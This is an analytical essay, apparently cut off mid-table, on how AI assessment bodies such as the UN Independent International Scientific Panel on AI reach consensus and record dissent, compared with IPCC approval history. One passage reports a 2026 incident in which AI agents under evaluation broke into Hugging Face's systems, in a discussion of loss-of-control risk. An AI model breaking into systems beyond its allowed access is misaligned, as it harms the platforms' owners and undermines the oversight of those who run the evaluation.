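Line-by-line approval is only a small part of the five to seven years that an IPCC assessment typically takes. For the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of a whole cycle, the procedures allow five to seven working days to approve a summary of up to 10 pages and adopt a longer text of up to 50. The two reviews normally take 16 weeks in total and can be shortened to 14, and governments should have the final text four weeks before they meet. An AI report that took five to seven years would be useless, but an annual one could fit in all these steps and still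 leave about 30 weeks for writing.

Government approval would make it harder to keep the text current. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC stopped accepting new literature one to three months before the final draft. With four more weeks before the approval meeting, even the newest AI results in an approved summary would be about two months old. Bengio's late note on o3 could not have been included, though he could have published it alongside the summary under his own name.

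Governments can also delay reports for reasons unrelated to wording. They control the IPCC's timetable as well as its summaries, and Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* describes how they repeatedly failed to agree on when the next assessment should appear. As a hurricane crossed the Caribbean, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, reportedly complained that delegates were "deliberating on pronouns and footnotes". An AI body could avoid disputes over timing by fixing its publication dates in its founding rules, while still letting governments negotiate the wording.

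The worry about vetoes is more serious, although formally no single state has one. *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) requires delegates to make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, the report should explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Slides posted by ENSSER (2025), a European network of scientists, quote this rule under the heading "consensus may not always be possible". In practice, Live Science reports, every line needs the consensus of all the governments present. A delegation willing to negotiate through the night can therefore win substantial concessions before anyone invokes the rule on differing views.

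The two-thirds vote that Morse and colleagues proposed would prevent a single government from blocking a sentence, but governments that lost the vote would be free to disown the sentence. In AI, they might include one of the few countries where companies build the most advanced systems. A footnote naming the state that objects would help in part, because that state would have implicitly accepted the other sentences. But the sentence with the footnote is likely to be the one that matters most to that state, and the main benefit of consent would be lost for that sentence.

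## View three: appointed scientists should agree among themselves

Under the third view, a fixed group of appointed scientists writes the report and works on each passage until enough of them accept it. No government can hold up a sentence, and a chair with strong opinions has to persuade the other members. An article in Global Observatory adds the diplomatic argument that states need a technical consensus before they can make a global commitment to protect people from AI harms. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works broadly this way, although it does not appear to have published rules for reaching agreement.

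### How the 40 members get their seats

The panel's founding document is resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It fills the 40 seats in four steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in autumn 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.
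2. He recommends 40 names, weighing expertise, discipline, geography and gender, with "due consideration" for people whom governments have nominated. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible.
3. The General Assembly appoints the members for three years. The first term runs from February 2026 to February 2029, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes.
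4. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. On 3 March 2026 they chose Bengio and Ressa, who has won the Nobel Peace Prize.

An early draft of the resolution, which the International Chamber of Commerce quoted in its comments (ICC (2025)), would have had the Secretary-General appoint the chairs of an Expert Committee and would have created a separate Advisory Committee. In the final version, governments still approve the members but have no say over who leads them.

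Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so after appointment, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. This matters because four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

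The panel's main task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It can also write thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

### Who comments and who decides

The resolution has no rule for how the panel should settle a disputed sentence. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of expediency. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and governance, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The UN panel has to write its own rules of procedure, whereas member states decide them at the IPCC.

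Secretary-General António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would establish their working methods within months, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. None appear to be public, so the division of roles has to be pieced together from other documents:

- **Members** decide. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims "full discretion" over the content, but it does not mention a vote or a threshold for agreement.
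- **Governments** can give their views in a General Assembly dialogue with the co-chairs, up to twice a year. A transcript from the United Nations (2026) records an informal briefing on 19 June, 12 days before the report came out. Whether delegates had seen a draft is unclear. They have no right of consent, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".
- **UN staff** help. Three people from the United Nations University supported the editing and drafting, and they answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, but the report does not explain what they did.
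- **Companies, civil society and outside scientists** have no formal right to comment. The panel lists no external reviewers and describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation" later.

The UN panel's process is much more closed than the one behind the International AI Safety Report. This better protects the panel from reviewers with a stake in the report, but it also leaves fewer outsiders to point out a missing hedge.

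### A month and a half of writing

The panel first met on 3 March and published its report on 1 July. It says it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa told reporters that the members had written the report in "about a month and a half" and that its numbers ran through May. The report has 58 pages and 386 references, and the time spent writing it was too short for review rounds as long as the IPCC's.

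The members state uncertainty in ordinary words, in ranges, and in a closing list of seven areas where they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They did not adopt a scale for likelihood or confidence.

The first concerns confidence in economic forecasts, which the panel says span an order of magnitude. Over ten years, cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity, and others expect it to add 5% to 7% to economic output. In a scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold. Readers get the range and some of the assumptions behind it. But if the full-automation scenario counts as a forecast, "an order of magnitude" greatly understates the spread, because a tenfold rise is a 900% increase, more than a hundred times the middle estimate.

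According to a footnote to the same passage, most of the disagreement among experts in one large survey came from their views on how labour markets would absorb AI, not on whether AI would advance. At the launch, Bengio gave nearly the opposite explanation, saying that economists who disagree typically have different pictures of where AI is heading. He was answering a reporter's question and may have had other economists in mind. The difference still matters to a finance ministry because, if the footnote is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would do little to narrow the range.

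The second passage is in a section on information, where the panel writes that there are "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Fifteen pages later, in a box on electoral integrity, it writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference, "while others contest that characterization". Anyone who reads only the earlier section won't learn that experts disagree.

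Jobs are one of the seven gaps. Relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel first treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results in different institutional environments. Later, in its list of gaps, it writes that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of labour-market effects. The later statement fits the evidence better, because the American figure covers one age group and the panel gives no age range for the Danish one. Institutions are therefore only one possible explanation for the contrast.

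For both elections and jobs, the members included the right hedge but put it many pages away from the claim it should limit. Nothing suggests that anyone asked them to do this. More likely, different members drafted different sections and nobody had time to compare them.

### A floor or a centre?

Ressa told reporters that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She argued that when 40 scientists from different contexts have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. The most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, she said, so the report contains "the minimum we all agree on". If she is right, readers can treat every warning as a lower bound on what the panel believes.

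A floor and a centre are different things, though. Suppose the members estimate the chance that an AI-enabled attack will cause a major blackout by 2030. Ten of them put it at 5%, twenty at 20% and ten at 50%. They could print any of these:

| Wording | Who could sign it |
|---|---|
| The chance is at least 5% | All 40 |
| The chance is about 20% | 20; ten find it too high and ten too low |
| The risk is real | All 40, though it tells a grid operator almost nothing |

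Only the first is a floor in a useful sense. The second is a centre, and for ten members it overstates the danger.

The report's disclaimer describes a text closer to the centre of the members' views, which cannot be the minimum they all agree on because individual members may reject parts of it. The panel writes that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

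Ressa also overlooks what happens to doubts. She is right that a contested finding may disappear for lack of agreement, which would make the report softer than many members would like. But a sentence such as "some members doubt this" needs agreement too. If 35 members accept a finding and five think the studies behind it are weak, the majority may see no reason to print the doubt, and the report will then sound more certain than the panel as a whole is. The same process could also remove contested claims about AI's benefits, in which case the report would understate the members' hopes as well as their fears.

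Readers cannot tell which of these happened, because the panel has published no drafts or records of its discussions and the resolution gives members no right to print a differing view. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for presenting a "smoothed" consensus when its task includes documenting disagreement. The paper asks the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions, and to use calibrated language. Dignum had not opposed the panel's creation, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

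They are slightly unfair to the report, because the panel does print disagreements among outside researchers, as the passages on forecasts and elections show. But it prints none among its own members. The panel has 40 people from 37 countries, in fields as far apart as philosophy and medicine, so it is hard to believe they had no disagreements.

At least one firm passage is hard to reconcile with the idea of a floor. The panel writes that "the most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture", meaning that governments should regulate how platforms and chatbots persuade people rather than police individual posts. Ressa, who has spent years warning about manipulation on social media, said this area contains the report's "strongest directional claim". Yet in the list of gaps, the members say the evidence on whether governance instruments work in practice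 is thin. If they had cut every claim to what all 40 could defend from the evidence, "most urgent" would have been an obvious phrase to cut.

The members may all have agreed with the sentence anyway, since people can share a conviction that goes beyond the data. The UN panel could guard against this with little effort by following the IPCC's advice to have members write down their own estimates first. If it published the spread of those estimates, readers could check whether the agreed wording claimed no more than each member believed.

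### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Several reporters at the launch asked why the panel had not told governments what to do. Bengio replied that recommendations would make its work "very politicized" and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He argued that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. The UN therefore has the panel assess the evidence and governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that companies and civil society also attend.

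The argument has some force. If a report recommended a tax on automation, a member whose government opposed the tax would have a reason to dispute the findings on job losses too. Without the recommendation, members can argue about the studies alone and have less to gain from changing "likely" to "may". Ressa thought leaving out recommendations made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

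Bengio mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example of the danger, but the IPCC's reports are also meant to be neutral on policy. Governments fight over the summaries because their approval is required and they can see what the findings imply. The UN panel avoids that fight mainly because its reports don't need governments' consent, and it would probably still avoid most of the fighting if it made a few recommendations.

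Staying out of politics is also harder than Bengio suggested. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity already reflects political assumptions about AI's role in society. The members went beyond choosing topics when they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists.

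These statements are in effect recommendations, and their wording obscures how uncertain the evidence is. In an open recommendation, the writers can state their goal and the evidence that the measure would achieve it. A sentence saying that something "is needed" looks like a finding, so readers will assume that studies support it, but no study can establish what is needed until someone has chosen a goal. The panel could fix this within its mandate by stating the goal as a condition. It could write, for example, that if governments want safer systems, the evidence that legal incentives would help is strong, mixed or weak.

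### Bengio's place in both reports

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report agree on a good deal, including that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI and that safety testing lags behind AI capabilities. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two are not independent checks on the same claims, though a minister who reads both may think they are.

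Suppose a team assessing thin evidence accepts a false claim one time in five. Two teams that work independently will both accept it one time in 25, so their agreement is strong support for a claim. If the second team takes the claim from the first, both will be wrong one time in five, and the second report adds no support even though it looks like an independent check.

The panel's report is partly independent of the International AI Safety Report. It cites the 2026 edition about seven times, including to support its passage on the "evidence dilemma" and its claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. On those points it partly repeats the earlier report. But Bengio has much less power at the UN. The resolution gives him no final say over wording, he shares the chair with Ressa, and 38 other members could object. The panel also covers subjects that the 2026 edition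 leaves out, such as AI's environmental impacts, and his other report can't have supplied the answer there.

Replacing Bengio in one of the two posts would help only somewhat, because both groups would still read much the same literature. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence if the panel went back to the original studies and published how it weighed them. Disagreement would also be informative, because if the panel softened a claim from Bengio's other report, readers would have good reason to think his colleagues had tested it.

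### The September brief and the plans for 2027

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members separated what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. They do not predict a severe loss of control, but they do not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a good hedge because it guards against both alarmed and complacent misreadings.

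The press release is firmer in places. One sentence, "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", has no range or condition attached. The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. A missing hedge would be easiest to overlook when the panel rushes to publish a brief about a recent incident in time for a summit.

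No other brief appears to have followed by early October, though the panel plans more, including briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. In its press release for the July launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027. According to a UN text reposted in beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. That leaves about ten months between the two reports, enough for the outside review that the first one lacked. Later in 2027, shortly after the members finish their first full report, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

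## View four: disagreement should be printed, not settled

When scientists or governments must all sign the same text, the easiest way to agree is to leave out whatever they disagree about. Supporters of this view would rather print the disagreement and name who holds each position. An IPCC lead author helped make this case in 2007.

### What a sea-level range left out

Princeton geoscientist Michael Oppenheimer, with O'Neill and colleagues, argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that governments now needed the IPCC to explore uncertainty fully more than they needed consensus from it. Their main example was sea-level rise. The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report had just projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100, using models that covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. The models left out the faster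 processes by which Greenland and West Antarctica were already losing ice. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes the article at length, and the extracts show how this affected the stated uncertainty. The previous assessment's summary gave a figure for what West Antarctica might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention that ice sheet. Its range for this century was also narrower, with a lower upper end. The headline claim became firmer even though recent observations had exposed how poor the ice-sheet models were, which gave scientists grounds for more doubt.

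This can happen without pressure from anyone. In an invented example, twelve experts have to agree on a range for sea-level rise at a port. All twelve accept that the processes they can model will add 20 to 60 cm. Four of them also see a one-in-five chance that an ice sheet will collapse and add another metre, while the other eight think nobody can put a number on that chance. The only range all twelve will sign is 20 to 60 cm, so they print that, and the port builds a wall for 60 cm. Four of the experts believe the wall has a 20% chance of failing, and none of the twelve believes the chance is zero, but the port's engineers can't learn this from the range. If they knew, they might pay a little more for foundations that could carry a higher wall later.

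Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that the parts people disagree about may matter most, because "that's where the big, big changes could be". The missing possibilities can be favorable too. He and his co-authors complained that most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came from models that omit the technical change climate policy would cause, which probably makes the cuts look more expensive than they would be.

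The IPCC's 2007 summary acknowledged that the ice sheets might contribute more, and the chapters described the limits of the models in detail. Oppenheimer complained that the IPCC didn't "say the two things at once", so reporters and officials took the range to be complete. He told Peck that the Danish author Bjørn Lomborg was using the range to argue that sea-level rise was not a serious problem.

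India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter of reply in which critics accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of "several misleading statements" and disputed their suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. That suggestion is the weaker part of the Oppenheimer group's argument because they inferred the cause, writing that the silence on West Antarctica "presumably" reflected a lack of consensus. If everyone writing the IPCC report had agreed that no model was good enough, they might have left out the same number.

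The article also cites a precedent from ozone research. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected ozone loss with models that left out certain chemical reactions, which most researchers had discounted. Some scientists were concerned about the gap, but official assessments generally played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The omitted reactions turned out to explain it. A printed dissent would have taken one line and might have warned governments years earlier. But in hindsight, this kind of example is easier to remember than the minority worries that came to nothing.

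### Remedies that go further than a footnote

Oppenheimer suggested that the IPCC try expert elicitation, in which small groups of scientists meet under controlled conditions and give their own probability estimates. These sometimes differ a good deal from the IPCC's. In the port example, elicitation would have shown the four estimates of 20% and the eight refusals to give a number. He and his co-authors also proposed short reports on single topics by smaller groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts", with full assessments no more than once a decade. Competing reports would let dissenters say the most, since each team could set out its whole case.

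Oppenheimer (2011) returned to the treatment of uncertainty in an essay in *Climatic Change*, as the IPCC was starting its Fifth Assessment Report. By then the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, had reviewed the IPCC and called for more consistency in how it described uncertainty. The IPCC's published scales help by letting readers compare "likely" in one chapter with "likely" in another, but they don't restore a possibility that the group has left out. The twelve experts could apply the likelihood scale perfectly to the processes they had agreed to assess and still print 20 to 60 cm.

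Printing dissent also appeals to people who think the IPCC is too sure of itself. *Reasoning About Climate Uncertainty* (Curry, 2011), a draft by a climatologist who has often criticised the IPCC, cited research by Jeroen van der Sluijs and others. That research found that the IPCC's consensus strategy "underexposes scientific uncertainties and dissent". Van der Sluijs argued that this leaves policy vulnerable to scientific error, and that issues without a consensus get too little attention even when they are relevant to policy.

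### Ireland's two notes

The International AI Safety Report has tried a modest version of this. Under the 2024 rules, members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted. One of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, then a state research funder, did so for the interim report of May 2024. His two notes appear on a page headed "Differing views".

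The first is about tone. Seoighe worried that the report was "excessively negative" overall. He accepted that Bengio and the writers had said the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought the language could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak "no matter what steps are taken". He warned that this could undermine the report's impact on policymakers.

The second is Seoighe's request that future editions assess what generative AI does to the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, covering social as well as technical aspects and the regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also wanted them to cover human and fundamental rights assessments, which can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

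Neither note disputes a stated probability. Suppose the writers had said that AI would "likely" cause large-scale unemployment by 2035, and a panel member had objected that the chance was nearer 20% because past waves of automation had created new jobs. Readers could then look up the evidence on past automation and decide who was right. An objection to tone gives them much less to check. Seoighe named no sentence that he thought was false, and said he worried about how policymakers would react to the text.

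The report also contained hardly any probabilities to dispute. Bengio had written in the conclusion that experts had no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur. The complaint about tone still involves a claim about probability, because a report that makes the future look bleak whatever anyone does implies that safeguards achieve little. If the report had put the chance of some serious harm at 10% without a safeguard and 4% with it, Seoighe could have said which figure he thought too high. As it was, the writers could have satisfied him by adding cheerful sentences about AI's benefits, without changing their assessment of any risk.

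The notes are in the third person ("Noted concern that…"), so they read like someone's summary of his objections, and no reply from the writers follows. They are also easy to miss on page 86, after the conclusion and a note from the Chair. The UK government described areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent" as "highlighted" in the interim report. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* is almost entirely about the disagreements in the main text, but it doesn't mention Seoighe's notes. This is only one article, but it fits Oppenheimer's point that readers miss a caveat when it is far from the claim it limits.

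When the full report came out in January 2025, Seoighe told Silicon Republic (*'The stakes are high'*, 2025) that he had acted as a conduit for Irish researchers, who were particularly vocal about human rights. Ireland had flagged objections in earlier drafts, he said, and "in fairness, the team in the UK, they address that in the subsequent versions". He explained that the report's purpose was to consider what could go wrong, and the article contains no complaint about tone.

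The text of the 2025 report only partly supports Seoighe's account. He said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group, but Bengio lists her among the senior advisers. The contents list has sections on bias, privacy and the manipulation of public opinion, as the interim report's did, but none on human rights, education or democratic processes. His account could still be right, because he said Ireland wanted "a reference" to individual rights, and a few sentences inside a chapter would be enough for that. Rights assessments, which his second note wanted treated properly, did not get their own section. The evidence that the writers met Ireland's objection is mainly Seoighe's word, though he had little reason to flatter them, since he was the one who had objected.

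Human rights became even less central in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues list them among the "broader concerns" they leave to other assessments, including the UN panel's. If Ireland had objected to reduced coverage of rights in 2024, its objection would have appeared in print. Readers of the 2026 edition can't tell whether Ireland's nominee objected, agreed or was never asked.

### Why are there no more printed dissents?

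Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists a section of differing views in its contents. The front matter of the two Key Updates, which lists the contributors and summarises the findings, has no differing views either. The rules also allowed differing views in footnotes, which a contents list would not show, so one of the texts could still contain an isolated dissent.

One explanation for the lack of notes is that nobody dissented from the text. People who disagree about AI can still agree on a text that describes their disagreement fairly. In Bengio, the 2025 contributors, who include the panel, wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". But a member who expects a slowdown and one who expects rapid progress can both accept the sentence "experts disagree about the pace of progress". If the writers described each side well, the lack of notes would be a sign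 of success.

Or the writers may have changed the text to settle objections before publication, so the members who raised them had no need of a note. Seoighe's account supports this for one country and one subject. It is also plausible for the rest, because the writers took about six months to produce the interim report and the contributors then had more than half a year to revise it.

A third possibility is that members had objections but chose not to print them. Dissenting publicly can be awkward for a government's nominee, particularly one also expected to promote the findings at home. No member appears to have publicly given this reason.

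Finally, the option to record dissent may have lapsed. This is unlikely for the 2025 edition, which the 2024 rules still covered, but it is a real possibility for the Key Updates and the 2026 edition, which those rules did not cover. In July 2025 the UK government's notice about the panel still included the words "dissenting views can be noted", though they may have been left over from 2024.

For 2025, the best-supported explanation is that disagreements were settled before publication, though this rests on one member's account. For 2026, there is no good way to choose between the explanations. The next report could remove most of the doubt by saying in one sentence that every panel member had the chance to record a differing view, and how many did.

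### Footnotes for governments

Morse and colleagues' proposal for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would allow much more printed dissent, by letting any of the 40 states on their proposed council add a footnote to the UN panel's annual report. They compared this to treaty reservations, which let a state join a treaty while rejecting individual paragraphs.

The comparison is limited because a state has the authority to change its own obligations through a reservation, whereas a government's footnote to a finding can't change the facts about AI. The footnote records the government's position, which is useful to diplomats, but by itself it isn't evidence that the finding is doubtful.

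For scientific disagreement, Morse and her colleagues proposed that the 15 to 20 independent experts drafting the report follow a norm of including "all credible positions", partly to inform readers of the underlying uncertainty. This would also make a joint text easier to write, since no one would have to give up a defensible view to reach agreement. Advisory councils for industry and for civil society could add footnotes too, but only if every member of the council approved, so a single company could not use a footnote to defend its own product.

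The UN panel could still adopt the norm of including all credible positions, since it writes its own working methods.

### False balance

Critics of printed dissent worry that readers will give a minority view the same weight as the main finding beside it. Herrando-Pérez and co-authors (2019) give them some support. They counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science part of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report and found the language "remarkably conservative", with an average confidence of only "medium". They wanted the IPCC to communicate uncertainty together with the overwhelming consensus that humans are changing the climate, and a page of dissents could make that consensus harder to see. Their count can't show that any particular hedge was unwarranted, though, because a medium rating is correct where the evidence is moderate.

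Oppenheimer expected sceptics to exploit any disagreement the IPCC printed. He told Peck that scientists could not let this paralyse them, and that policymakers understood the big picture well enough to cope with the details. His answer relied on the almost two decades the IPCC had spent establishing the basic findings by 2007. Much less has been established about AI. Bengio wrote in 2024 that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science". When the science is unsettled, a false appearance of consensus is more likely, so dissent is more informative, but a minister also has less background knowledge with which to judge a dissenter.

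Better drafting can deal with much of the problem. An invented example for a panel of 40 might read:

> AI agents will likely handle most routine customer service by 2030. Four of the 40 authors put the chance below 30%, because many firms have gone back to human staff after trials.

Here readers learn, next to the claim, how many people disagree, by how much and why. They should also learn whether the four are the panel's only specialists in customer service, since a head count treats every member as equally informed. The 2026 AI report similarly uses forecasts to show the spread of opinion, without naming anyone.

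Admitting only credible positions would keep out cranks, but someone would have to decide which positions are credible. Under the plan by Morse and colleagues, the expert committee would decide by consensus, so the members a dissenter disagrees with could keep the dissent out. A fairer rule would let any author print a short dissent that cites evidence, and the Chair would check only that the citation is accurate.

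### Political footnotes

Governments might also use footnotes to discredit findings they dislike. The labour ministry in the earlier example could claim in a note that AI assistants might save no time, even though no trial had found this. If 40 states each added one such note to a ten-page summary, it would have an average of four per page.

Even so, this would be better than putting the same false doubt in the text. The scientists' range of 10% to 40% would stay unchanged, and readers would know which government wanted 0%. A ministry that has to put its name to a claim without evidence also risks some embarrassment.

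Morse and colleagues did not require states to give reasons for their footnotes, but that condition would be easy to add. If a state cited a study, its note could appear beside the finding, as a dissenting scientist's would. Objections without evidence could go in an annex, where diplomats would find them and readers would not mistake them for scientific disputes.

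## What happens to stated confidence when governments must consent

None of the international AI reports has needed governments' consent, so they can't show whether requiring it weakens stated confidence. Someone who distrusts government approval would expect "very likely" to become "likely" by the end of the meeting, while a supporter would reply that the scientists in the room can refuse any change the evidence doesn't justify. The IPCC has asked for governments' consent since 1990, and the records of three of its meetings are detailed enough to show roughly what governments changed.

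### Madrid, 1995: one adjective

In November 1995, delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve a summary of the physical science of climate change. Houghton, the scientist who co-chaired the meeting, later published the draft and final wording of the two sentences that caused the most trouble.

The first dealt with studies that compare the pattern of warming in climate models with the pattern in observations. According to the draft, "more convincing evidence" of a human effect was emerging from these studies. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait asked for "some preliminary evidence" instead. They had some basis for this, because the draft of the underlying chapter used the word "preliminary" about the studies. Every other delegate who spoke argued that the evidence in the chapter was better than that. After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence", with a footnote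 recording the two countries' dissent. They later had the footnote withdrawn.

The draft's second sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate." Saudi Arabia objected that this was far too strong, because the IPCC had written in 1990 that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. For over an hour, delegates tried different verbs and adjectives, including "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable". They agreed on "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

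The probability did not change, because the approved sentence kept the draft's phrase "the balance of evidence suggests", which has no published meaning and could stand for 55% or 90%. The claim itself became slightly firmer, from saying only that a human influence existed to saying that it is large enough to detect. "Appreciable" would have been stronger still, because it implies a sizeable effect. The states that wanted softer wording did not get it in either sentence.

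Houghton wrote that the approved text was clearer and more accurate than the draft, but he was judging a meeting he had run. He credits the British delegate with suggesting "discernible", but according to NCSE, an American science education group, the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, took the word from the delegate and proposed it himself. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these meetings, describes Saudi Arabia dropping an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. It also describes the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al-Sabban clashing with Ben Santer, lead author of the IPCC chapter, and telling him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". In all these accounts the objectors were nearly alone, which probably protected the wording as much as the scientists' authority did.

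The next accusation was that the text had become too firm. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, charged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had altered Santer's chapter after governments approved it. The chapter had changed, but Seitz had compared two versions of the text, which could show that a hedge was removed but not why. According to Houghton, several governments, particularly the United States, had pointed out before the meeting that the chapter's opening summary did not match its conclusions, and the meeting accepted their requests for revision.

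### Brussels, 2007: a missing label

Working Group II, the part of the IPCC that assesses the impacts of climate change, met in Brussels in April 2007. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), 366 people attended. Participants disputed the label "very high confidence". *The Politics of Approval* cites press reports that a lead author walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia had lowered the stated certainty of a finding, but notes that accounts differ.

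The published summary states that evidence from all continents and most oceans "shows" that regional climate changes are affecting many natural systems. This sentence has no confidence level and is probably the disputed finding. If it is, Brussels is the only one of the three cases where governments changed the stated confidence but not the factual claim.

Without a confidence label, readers who know the IPCC's vocabulary can no longer rank the finding against labelled ones. But to an ordinary reader, "shows" sounds firmer than "very high confidence", which admits a small chance of error. A government that wanted the finding to look less certain may therefore have made it look more certain to the general public.

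The final draft of a second sentence from Brussels, as quoted in AP's *Warnings over diluted climate report* (2007), put roughly 20–30% of species "likely to be at high risk of irreversible extinction" if the world warmed by about 1.5 to 2.5°C. Ian Burton, who attended for the Stockholm Environment Institute, told AP that governments had "diluted" this. The published version keeps the percentage and "likely", but applies them to species "assessed so far" and to an "increased" risk. The limit to assessed species is a reasonable hedge, since nobody had studied the rest. Replacing "high" with "increased" is harder to defend without knowing the reason for it, because a risk that rises from 1% to 2% has also increased.

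At the meeting on physical science the same year, China and Saudi Arabia proposed deleting "very" from the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. The published summary kept "very likely".

Like oil exporters and developing countries, the United States asked for hedges. It wanted several qualifications added to a passage on tropical cyclones in another 2007 summary, according to Third World Network, a campaign group. The approved text reports more intense cyclones in the North Atlantic and only "limited evidence" of an increase elsewhere. The group does not quote the draft, so its account can't show whether the Americans were obstructing a finding or correcting an overstatement.

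### Berlin, 2014: what governments deleted

Working Group III assesses ways of cutting emissions, so its findings are the closest to what governments negotiate. When it met in Berlin in April 2014, governments were also preparing the treaty they would adopt in Paris the following year.

The first material governments removed was a set of figures that grouped countries by region or income. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, explained that the material showed emissions from industrialised countries levelling off in the last decade while those of upper-middle-income countries grew rapidly. Some governments feared that negotiators would use it to argue that upper-middle-income countries should accept new duties. After a small group of delegates and authors failed to resolve the problem in three days, the meeting dropped the topic, cutting both the figures and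 the related text. *The Politics of Approval* reports that four figures were cut, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, count three, made up of ten panels.

The section on international cooperation lost most of its text in a single night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the underlying chapter, described what happened in a letter to the working group's co-chairs. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) made the letter public a week later. The full meeting reached the section at about ten on Friday evening and could not agree to work on it, so the co-chairs gave a smaller group two hours to find acceptable text. Several of the delegates in that group, perhaps most, were negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were being asked to approve an assessment of their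 own work. By Stavins's account, they would accept the section only if nearly every sentence that made any one government uncomfortable was removed, which cut almost 75% of it. The full meeting approved the remainder at about three in the morning.

Stavins attached both versions to his letter, and RWL, a contributor to an online forum on geoengineering, merged them so that readers could compare the paragraphs. Some of the changes were:

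| Subject | Authors' draft, 7 April | Approved text, 12 April | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
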